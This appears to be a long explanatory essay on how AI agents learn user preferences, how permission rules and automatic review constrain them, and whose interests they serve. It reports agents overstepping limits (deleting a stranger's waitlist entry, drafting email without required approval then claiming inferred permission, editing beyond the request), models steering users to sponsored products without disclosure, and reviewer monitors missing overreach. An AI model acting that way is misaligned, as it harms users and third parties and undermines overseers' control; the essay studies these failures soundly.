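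VitaBench 2.0 tests whether agents can infer users' preferences from their past activity. Chen, Zhang and colleagues created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them and scattered clues to those preferences through conversations, orders, reviews and searches, along with irrelevant activity. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about half the time when it could read a user's entire history, and it succeeded in all four attempts on only about a third of tasks. Most models did worse as the history grew.

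The models typically erred by picking something popular or highly rated instead of what the user's history suggested. But inferring preferences was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave the models the user's true preferences, the average score rose from 46% to 51% for Claude models and from 44% to 53% for DeepSeek models. Some of the remaining failures came from misusing tools, but in an analysis of the DeepSeek runs, most failures involved preferences, including cases in which the agent neglected them when choosing.

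Even an agent that inferred a user's habits perfectly from past behaviour could be wrong about what they want now. Someone who asks for help with their diet after two years of ordering takeaways probably doesn't want the agent to order another one. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *AI Alignment Dialogues* about agents that help people to exercise or eat better, and therefore prefer agents that talk to users directly about their goals and values.

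### Storing preferences

An agent that asks the same question every week is tiresome, so many agents write notes on what they have learned. The notes may be a file that the model reads in full or a database from which the harness retrieves the entries most similar to the current request. (If the harness also enforces a note, such as a spending limit, it becomes a standing permission rule.)

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested both kinds of memory on preferences about how an agent should behave, such as how much it explains and whether it confirms before acting. They based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and changed the names so that models couldn't rely on having read about the shows. Each user worked with the agent in 99 sessions covering four months, and revealed preferences by reacting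 to what it did.

| Memory | Chose the setting the user preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Three retrieval systems | 49.9% to 50.0% |
| A file read in full | 59.2% |

Choosing at random would have scored 45.2%, so the retrieval systems were nearly useless for this purpose. In a sample of decisions, the entries they retrieved contained a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. When an agent had to decide whether to send an unprompted reminder to a user who had objected to one before, one system found the old reminder but not the objection. A search for similar text finds earlier work on the same subject, but it can miss a comment like "please don't do that again," which doesn't name a subject.

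A different problem was that the file recorded preferences without recording when they applied. Some users wanted different treatment at work and at home. The agent got both right in only 14% of such cases with the file, compared with 22% with no memory. For example, one user asked the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The agent recorded this as a general rule and later applied it at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together.

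When Li and colleagues told the agents the correct setting outright, they chose it at least 96% of the time. But for the five hardest settings, a judge found that only 60% of the correct choices led to a reply that properly followed the setting. For example, one agent chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

Both benchmarks use invented people. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that most tests of long-term personalisation use synthetic facts or scripted histories, and may not show how well an agent would update what it knows in real use.

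### Simulating the user from a description

An agent can also work from a description of the user, or *persona*, such as "You are shopping for Sarah, who values tradition." The model then draws on what it has learned about such people. This approach needs no user history and can cover situations the user never mentioned.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how such descriptions change what agents do on a screen. The researchers built six kinds of website, modelled on Amazon, Airbnb and others, and set 14 tasks, such as buying milk and booking a hotel. Four agents did the tasks with one of 12 descriptions or with none. Six descriptions named broad values, such as frugality, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and six named concrete preferences, such as vegan food or luxury. The researchers analysed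 the 427 runs in which the agent reached the end, about three-quarters of the total.

The descriptions affected how the agents shopped. Agents shopping for someone who valued universalism chose organic products, and those shopping for someone who valued tradition looked for family-owned businesses. Agents given a broad value usually reasoned about what it meant on that page, compared several items and weighed considerations against each other, while those given a concrete preference more often went straight to the matching filter.

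But discount and bestseller badges often kept agents from acting on the user's values. With a value in its instructions, the GPT-4o agent averaged 5.9 steps in tasks without badges and 2.6 in tasks with them. Only six tasks had badges, so differences between tasks may explain some of the gap, though the effect held up when the researchers controlled for task type. Agents told to be frugal consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Some agents wrote about the user's value and then ignored it. One planned to look for a long-established café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. In its reasoning, another agent described organic milk as innovative.

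Runs that fitted the stated value took about 1.8 more steps on average than runs that went against it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call this relationship medium to large, but their test statistic implies that fit with the value accounts for about 3% of the variation in steps, not the 13% they report. Making agents take more steps may therefore do little to improve their choices.

Even without a description, the agents favoured low prices and high ratings, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret as frugality and conformity. Every carton of milk and pair of headphones they bought was among the cheapest 40% on offer. Users who would rather pay for quality therefore have to say so, while thrifty users get a suitable agent by default.

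Reusens and colleagues list other problems that researchers have found with personas. Models don't follow personas consistently, especially when the preferences are unusual, and they fall back on stereotypes. If a user is described as a 70-year-old widow, for example, the model's responses may reflect how people write about widows more than what she is like.

These defaults could also affect markets. Human shoppers differ in income, taste and experience, so their demand is spread over many products. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products, and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially. If ten million people let the same model choose their milk, a small bias in the model could put a dairy out of business. If agents knew their individual users better, demand would presumably spread out again. The paper is theoretical,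 and nobody has yet seen a market in which most buyers are agents.

### Training a personal reward model

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots reflect the average taste of many raters. In principle, a developer could train one for each user, or even a separate copy of the whole model, but that would be expensive and would need far more choices than most people ever make in front of an agent. Reusens and colleagues describe a cheaper method called LoRe (low-rank reward modelling). It learns a few base rewards from many people and then represents each user *u* as a mixture of them:

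*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *c*₁*r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *c*ₖ*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*).

The base rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the same for everyone. Only the weights *c*₁ to *c*ₖ differ between users, so a few of a user's choices may be enough to estimate them.

Suppose there are two base rewards, thrift and comfort. The early flight scores 2 for thrift and −1 for comfort, and the later one scores 0 for thrift and 1 for comfort. A user who weights thrift at 0.8 and comfort at 0.2 gets a reward of 1.4 from the early flight and 0.2 from the later one. By the logistic formula for raters' choices, this user would pick the early flight about 77% of the time. With the weights reversed, the figure is 23%, and with equal weights it is 50%.

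The method fails when a preference isn't a mixture of the base rewards. For example, if a traveller refuses to fly with an airline because it once lost their luggage, no combination of thrift and comfort can represent that preference. The model will infer a different one from the refusals, perhaps for more expensive flights, and apply it where it doesn't belong. The user could have prevented this mistake by mentioning the airline in a single sentence.

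### Preferences that change or don't exist yet

What an agent learns about its user by any of these five methods can go out of date. Chen, Tielman and colleagues give the example of John, who asks an agent to remind him to exercise and later gets tired of the schedule. An agent that saw him skipping sessions might infer that he had lost his motivation. In their imagined dialogue, the agent asks John if this is the case, he replies that he just wants more variety, and he and the agent add swimming.

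Agents aren't yet good at keeping up with such changes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, each user changed five preferences after something went wrong. Agents chose correctly both before and after the change in about 25% of cases with a memory file and in 11% without memory.

An agent should therefore lose confidence in a preference as time passes. Suppose the agent in the flight example was 97% sure in March that its user preferred the early flight, and there is a 5% chance that the user's preference has reversed since then. Its confidence is now about 92%, below the 95% threshold, so it should ask again.

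Other preferences form only when people see the options. One participant interviewed by Goyal and colleagues read in a transcript that the agent had agreed to a phone call with the buyer. The participant didn't mind but would have liked the agent to ask first, then reflected that they hated phone calls and were glad the agent was taking this one. They probably didn't have a settled view before reading the transcript. If the agent had asked beforehand, it would have got an answer, but the participant might not have stood by it.

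This affects when an agent should ask. If it asks "early or late flight?" before searching, the user has to choose without knowing the prices. If it searches first, it can report that the early flight leaves at six and saves $12, and most people will know at once what they want. Goyal and colleagues suggest something similar for longer tasks. The agent would simulate how a negotiation might go and ask the user about the likely dilemmas before the real negotiation begins.

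But whoever picks the options also influences the answer. An agent that shows only two flights, one with a discount label, may create the preference that it then satisfies. Chen, Tielman and colleagues cite a similar worry that the makers of health apps could use what they learn about people to steer them towards the company's ends. They think that an open conversation makes such manipulation less likely. It probably does, but a salesperson can also manipulate a customer in an open conversation.

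### The privacy cost

Asking the user a question about a flight reveals one fact about them, while inferring the answer may require the agent to keep years of bookings, searches and messages. The retrieval systems that Li and colleagues tested stored details of what the user had done, when and with whom, but chose no better than an agent with no memory. A user would have given up privacy without any benefit, at least for these preferences.

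Stored information can also leak. Several of the people Goyal and colleagues interviewed feared that a buyer might trick the agent into revealing their phone number or address. An agent selling a camera may well need the address to arrange a meeting, so withholding it entirely isn't always practical.

Knowing the reason for a preference can help an agent handle cases the user never mentioned, but the reason may be sensitive. One user in VitaBench 2.0 avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition. An agent can order dinner knowing only the preference, so discarding the reason would help keep medical information private. But if a restaurant's only remaining mild dish is very greasy, an agent that knows about the condition might check with the user before ordering it, whereas one that knows only to avoid spicy food would have no reason to.

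## Can permissions and approvals stand in for alignment?

An agent will sometimes guess wrong, however well it learns its user's preferences. A *permission rule* is a setting that makes the harness allow, ask about or block a kind of action, which can limit the damage from a wrong guess. If permission rules, approvals and undo work well enough together, people could use agents widely without waiting for them to be well aligned.

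### The case for limits

The harness decides which tool calls run, so it can refuse any that fall outside a safe range. The user's worst possible loss then depends on that range, not on the model's judgement. Even a badly aligned agent can be worth using for low-stakes tasks, and such limits could make many more tasks low-stakes.

Limits of this kind protect against more than overreach. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points out that even a perfectly aligned model can do something dangerous if nothing around it constrains its actions. An attacker who takes over a model gains nothing if the surrounding software blocks the action the attacker wants.

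People already rely on permissions with each other. A firm, for example, will give a new employee a company card with a spending limit without first finding out whether she shares its values. Users can also check a rule by reading it, which nobody can yet do with a model's values. And most consumers say they would accept an agent for most uses if they could approve or undo its actions.

The argument depends on whether anyone can define the safe range to exclude harmful actions and still leave the agent enough room to be useful.

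### Three ways to decide what an agent may do

The simplest design is *approval of every action*. The harness shows the user each tool call and waits for a yes or no. The user keeps full control but has to pay attention throughout.

In *automatic review*, a second model makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version in the company's coding agent:

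1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can look over later.
2. Other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to a reviewing model. It gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt.
3. If it blocks the action, it considers the same case again, this time with written reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

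The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. A reviewer that followed these instructions might have stopped Andrew Bird's agent, which seems to have taken his question about the gym's waiting list as a request.

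With *standing rules*, users decide in advance what an agent may do. They might let it send messages freely, tell it to ask before spending money, and forbid it to delete anything. An "allow" or "never" rule covers every later case of that kind, but under an "ask" rule the user still has to decide each one.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals from researchers and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. For example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and when asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's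 access to a folder. ChatGPT asked about every action that its permission settings covered, but its separate agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely.

The researchers' proposals had a different weakness. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

In August 2026, Anthropic went further and made automatic review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. It is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most of the company's other Claude apps would follow.

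### What happened when users wrote the rules

Standing rules look like the best compromise, because the user sets the limits once and the harness applies them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as tidying an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

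One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had already decided which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant. People in the third group wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Any other action ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Wrote their own rules |
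|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After Yan adjusted for differences between actions and their order, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions run, so the groups that blocked more overreach weren't just refusing everything.

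The rules left most decisions to the participants, who had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and referred 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

If they had approved these actions only as often as the first group did, their rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than reviewing each action individually. Their protection was therefore weaker because of how they responded to the prompts. They don't seem to have been rushing, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group. Perhaps they assumed that, because they had written rules, whatever still reached them was fairly safe, but the study can't show whether they did.

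Under automatic review, the reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so the 53.9% measures the participants' decisions rather than the model's. The study therefore can't show what happens when the model misses an overreaching action.

The study also had no real consequences for participants, who received $10 for about 11 minutes and had no money or messages at risk. The four categories were broad, which may have pushed people towards "ask". Yan recruited some of the rule-writers separately after random assignment had ended, but the gaps were larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) among the 94 people recruited before then.

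A more basic objection is that approving an action arguably makes it part of the agent's mandate. Nearly all participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may simply have thought it a good idea. But before the simulated day, they had said what an agent should do in similar cases. When an "ask" rule made the agent request approval for a kind of action they had said it should *never* take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Some may have had good reason to change their minds, but an approval is clearly weaker evidence of what a person wants than it seems.

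Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so users are unlikely to notice that one design protects them less than another.

### Why approval fails

The most obvious problem is the number of permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently object when it seems worth the effort.

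To measure how much people miss, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while automatic review blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They blocked only six commands that automatic review had allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%.

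Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since automatic review lets its agent work longer without stopping. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the general finding is believable. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work and surveyed 115 more. Fewer than half of those they asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent "kind of defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds. Another said they would read nothing at all under a three-hour deadline.

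Such habits are easy to understand, because if one prompt in 500 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 499 times and learns that reading them is a waste of time. Poor checking can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier worked example, at a 10% misstep rate, an $8 check that caught only 13.6% of missteps would save the user about $4.

Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may be unable to tell what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the user would see the same prompt, but the command deletes the source code and its history because a file inside the project redefines what "clean" means.

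The names of tools can be just as unhelpful, so Yan also built software that uses a model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. (The experiment with participants used labels that researchers had checked, so these errors didn't affect it.)

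Plain descriptions of actions probably help people catch the ones they should block. Everyone in Yan's study read in ordinary language what an action would do, and those asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overreach. Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share of commands, even though the commands were clearly dangerous. But the two studies differed in many other ways, including how many prompts people had already seen.

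The last problem is that overreach often looks helpful, and plain language doesn't solve it. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. People easily accept an action that seems to belong to the task, and an agent trying to complete the task will mostly propose such actions.

### How well automatic review works

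A reviewing model doesn't get tired, but it does make mistakes. In a test by Anthropic, its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. An earlier approval of something similar could also mislead the reviewer. The company tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

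Automatic review therefore moves part of the need for alignment to a second model, which has to work out what the user has authorized. This may be an easier job than the agent's. The reviewer judges one action at a time and has no task of its own to finish, so it has less reason to interpret the user's words broadly.

Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This can be consistent with using automatic review for routine actions, because someone who looks closely at one important change may do much better than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt.

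Reviewers also can't judge what they can't see. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. For each, they made a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's automatic review, 62.7% still did. (They used a model from OpenAI as the reviewer, so this tests Anthropic's design more than its actual product.)

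Their alternative, Caper, tries each command before deciding on it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no access to the internet.
2. It runs the command there and records what changes, including any attempt to connect to the outside.
3. A reviewing model reads a short report of these effects and compares them with what the user asked for.
4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why.

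With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. The same reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of the twins because it could not tell them from the dangerous tasks. On a separate set of 682 tasks from other researchers, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for Claude Code's automatic review. The second set is the fairer test because Wu and colleagues designed the first around the weakness that Caper fixes and ran each of its tasks only once.

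### Where limits work well

Permissions work best when the harm depends on something software can check without understanding the user. Money is the clearest case. A $100 spending cap would have kept the assistant in OpenAI's white paper from buying a plane ticket to Japan, even if it still misunderstood what the user's cheesecake request required.

Narrow credentials similarly limit what an agent can access. An agent that only sorts email needs to read and file messages, but not to send them or delete them permanently. If its login doesn't allow those actions, it can't take them even if it tries. Anthropic describes an employee asking an agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to use a role with full control over the whole account, and the company's automatic review blocked it. A login that couldn't grant such a role would also have blocked the attempt, without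 a reviewer having to judge it.

Credentials can also expire. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is complete. This deals with *lingering authority*, where an agent keeps a permission it no longer needs.

People like such limits in principle. Of the respondents Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read things than to grant it other kinds of access, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. But narrow limits take effort to set up, and many users give up on them. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

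Undo helps in a different way, because the user doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action, and how, so people can save their attention for the actions they can't take back. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

However, an undo feature can reverse only changes within the system that provides it. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which lets an agent run commands, shows the agent what changed and leaves it to reverse any damage. On the set of 682 tasks, slightly more runs ended in harm with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval at all (19.7%), because an agent that can restore files still can't recall a password it has sent. Caper avoids this only by cutting off the internet during the trial. That works for rebuilding a program, but an agent can't book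 a restaurant offline or rehearse a purchase in a copy of the shop. Undoing such errands depends on whether the business offers a refund or free cancellation.

### Permitted but still unwanted

A spending limit can't always block unwanted purchases without also blocking wanted ones. In Yan's simulated day, the user needed a $35 ride to the airport. The agent also tried to buy $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, neither of which anyone had asked for. Any cap on single purchases that allows the ride also allows the other two.

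With a total budget of $40, the harness would block both unwanted purchases only if the agent booked the ride first, leaving $5. But half of the study's design had the agent try to buy the insurance before the ride. That would leave $28, which is too little for the ride but enough for the lounge pass. The user would end up with insurance and a lounge pass but no ride to the airport, even though the agent stayed within the limit.

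A rule that allowed payments only to the ride company would work. But the user would have to think of it beforehand and write another for the next errand. Permission rules are incomplete for the same reasons instructions are.

Users of coding agents regularly find that an agent has done things they permitted but did not ask for. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and rewritten the project's introduction. Neither agent had exceeded its permissions. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that none of those on access control dealt with harmless-looking actions outside the user's request.

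Refusals can be as ambiguous as permissions. A third interviewee denied several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent's alternative respected the reason for the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to distinguish forbidding one action, such as opening a password file, from forbidding any solution that requires the password.

Software could try to learn what a user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 205 people about when they would let an agent use their data, and describes a model that predicts such decisions. This could greatly reduce the number of prompts. But if people approve requests because they are tired, a model trained on their approvals will repeat their careless decisions. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Yan proposes a safer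 version that would detect a pattern, such as repeated approval of messages to one person, and ask the user to confirm a narrow rule for it.

The gym case shows how much a rule would need to take into account. Bird's agent couldn't have booked anything without permission to make changes on the booking site. A rule against deleting entries might have protected the stranger, if the harness could detect that the request was a deletion, but it would also have kept the agent from cancelling Bird's own classes. A rule against deleting *other people's* entries would have avoided that problem, but the harness would have had to identify whose entry it was. Even that rule wouldn't have covered the early bookings, which broke the gym's limit without deleting anything. Permissions can replace alignment where someone can describe the harm in advance in terms that software can check, which is hard to do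 for fairness to other people in a queue.

Still, firms would need permissions even if their agents understood every user perfectly. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people with conflicting goals. Some customers may want it to do things they have no right to, such as accessing another customer's account. The better the agent is at giving people what they want, the more the firm needs limits that customers can't talk it out of.

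## Whose preferences should an agent follow when they conflict?

Andrew Bird didn't want his agent to delete a stranger from the gym's waiting list. If he had wanted this, the deletion would have matched his instruction, preferences and values, and the stranger would still have lost the place. Better guesses about what users want can't prevent that kind of wrong, so somebody has to decide how much the stranger's interests count.

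### Four parties

People often think of alignment as a relationship between a machine and whoever it should obey. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that it involves four parties: the agent, the user, the developer, and society, which includes people who don't use agents. They consider an agent misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and list six ways this can happen:

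| Favoured | At the expense of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | The agent manipulates the user to reach its own goals |
| Agent | Society | The agent manipulates the user in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people or passes costs on to them |
| Developer | User | The agent manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while creating undue risk for others |
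| Society | User | The agent unduly limits users' freedom for the sake of national security |

An agent is also misaligned if it harms its user or society without benefiting anyone, for example because it breaks.

The list doesn't include favouring the user at the developer's expense. An agent might protect its user's privacy so well that the developer loses access to valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues think such an agent could be aligned but not commercially viable.

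A lot depends on what counts as favouring the user "disproportionately". An agent that books the last table in a restaurant favours its user over the next caller, and few people would object. Gabriel and colleagues accept that an assistant should be somewhat partial to its user. They also doubt that weighing benefits against harms can settle every conflict, because people have rights. For example, if someone asks the agent where the user's sister is staying, she has a right to privacy however much that person wants to know.

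### When users want what is bad for them

Suppose a user has asked her agent to help her save for a house, and at midnight she tells it to buy a $900 guitar. Whether the guitar is good for her depends partly on what well-being is. Gabriel and colleagues describe three main theories:

- Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they would want to know how much she will enjoy the guitar.
- Desire theorists count the fulfilment of what she wants, but disagree about which wants matter. Some give priority to what she wants her life to be like overall, and others to what she would want if she were well informed and had thought it over.
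- Objective list theorists think that things such as knowledge and deep relationships are good for people however they feel about them. Somebody then has to write the list.

None of these theories implies that the agent should refuse to buy the guitar. Even if it's bad for her, the money is hers to spend. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend that an assistant help people make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best. The agent could tell her that the guitar would delay the house by two months, then buy the guitar if she still wants it.

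Deciding which preference to follow is harder when a user's values are changing. If she has learned something new, her latest preference is better informed than the old one. But people also change through drift, choice or addiction, and then neither preference is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an agent that serves only current preferences may change them. For similar reasons, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues want agents to support people's long-term flourishing as well as their short-term wishes (*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, 2025).

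Users could reduce the problem by setting limits on themselves in advance. Suppose a user tells her agent not to let her spend more than $200 after ten at night, then late one night asks it to buy a guitar that costs more. The conflict is between two of her own instructions, and she gave the first one for this situation. She could still insist that she had changed her mind, and the agent might not be able to tell whether she had reconsidered or was giving in to temptation. Waiting until morning to buy a guitar, though, would do her very little harm.

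### When someone pays for the recommendation

In April 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested what models do when the company deploying them has something to sell, in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They told 23 models to help users book flights and suggested, but did not require, that the models prioritise sponsoring airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

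Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of users who seemed poor. Although Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight relatively rarely, it failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time in a test of disclosure.

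The experiment shows that a company can turn many of these models against their users with a mild hint that the users never see. It doesn't show that the models would do this without a hint. Because the users were invented, it also can't show how real people would have responded.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

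| How the product promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy score counts people who noticed no bias as zero. Persuasion had a very large effect, and labels didn't reduce it by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that requiring companies to label advertisements would not solve the problem.

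It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the rest. After people learned which books had been promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the chatbot group and one point in the search group. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote something that wouldn't sell on its merits. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out more generally that experiments on what shopping agents select don't measure how much the user benefits.

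Advertising also pays for services that people might not otherwise get. In the economic model from *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), some people on a fully ad-funded plan are better off than they would be if the platform offered only subscriptions, but people on ad-free and partly ad-funded plans are worse off.

Sellers can also try to influence agents they don't control. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges built into web pages. More reasoning changed which nudges worked but didn't remove the bias. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites research in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed, so a shop could do better by replacing its advertisements with endorsement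 badges. An agent can also reveal information that sellers can use against its user. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer how much a person would pay from how the person's agent describes them. For example, a hotel might infer that a guest would pay more if the agent mentioned that the guest was a surgeon.

But agents can also protect their users. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by agents running on five models. The agents searched more extensively than people did, and a product's low position on the page deterred them less. Users can also defend themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested. However, the request doesn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and users who don't suspect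 any steering have no reason to add it.

### A legal duty of loyalty

In many countries, the law makes lawyers and financial advisers *fiduciaries*, who must put a client's interests first even when they could profit at the client's expense. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose the same duty for companies that develop or deploy agents, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare. The companies would have to act in users' best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest.

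Genasci Smith and colleagues' main example is Amazon, whose agent Alexa for Shopping uses a user's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon earns money from its own sales and from advertisers. They point out that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, though they don't show that Amazon steers users.

They consider disclosure inadequate because users can't see the options that an agent rejected. The e-book experiment supports them, since most people failed to identify the promoted books even when these were labeled. An agent can also steer users without recommending a product. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* notes that an agent that advises its user to "check reviews before buying" may be giving neutral advice or sending customers to a particular review site.

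In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August. It would require providers of agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and bar them from having their agents benefit the provider "to the detriment of the user". The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report with a weaker minimum requirement, that users should know when an agent is working for a company.

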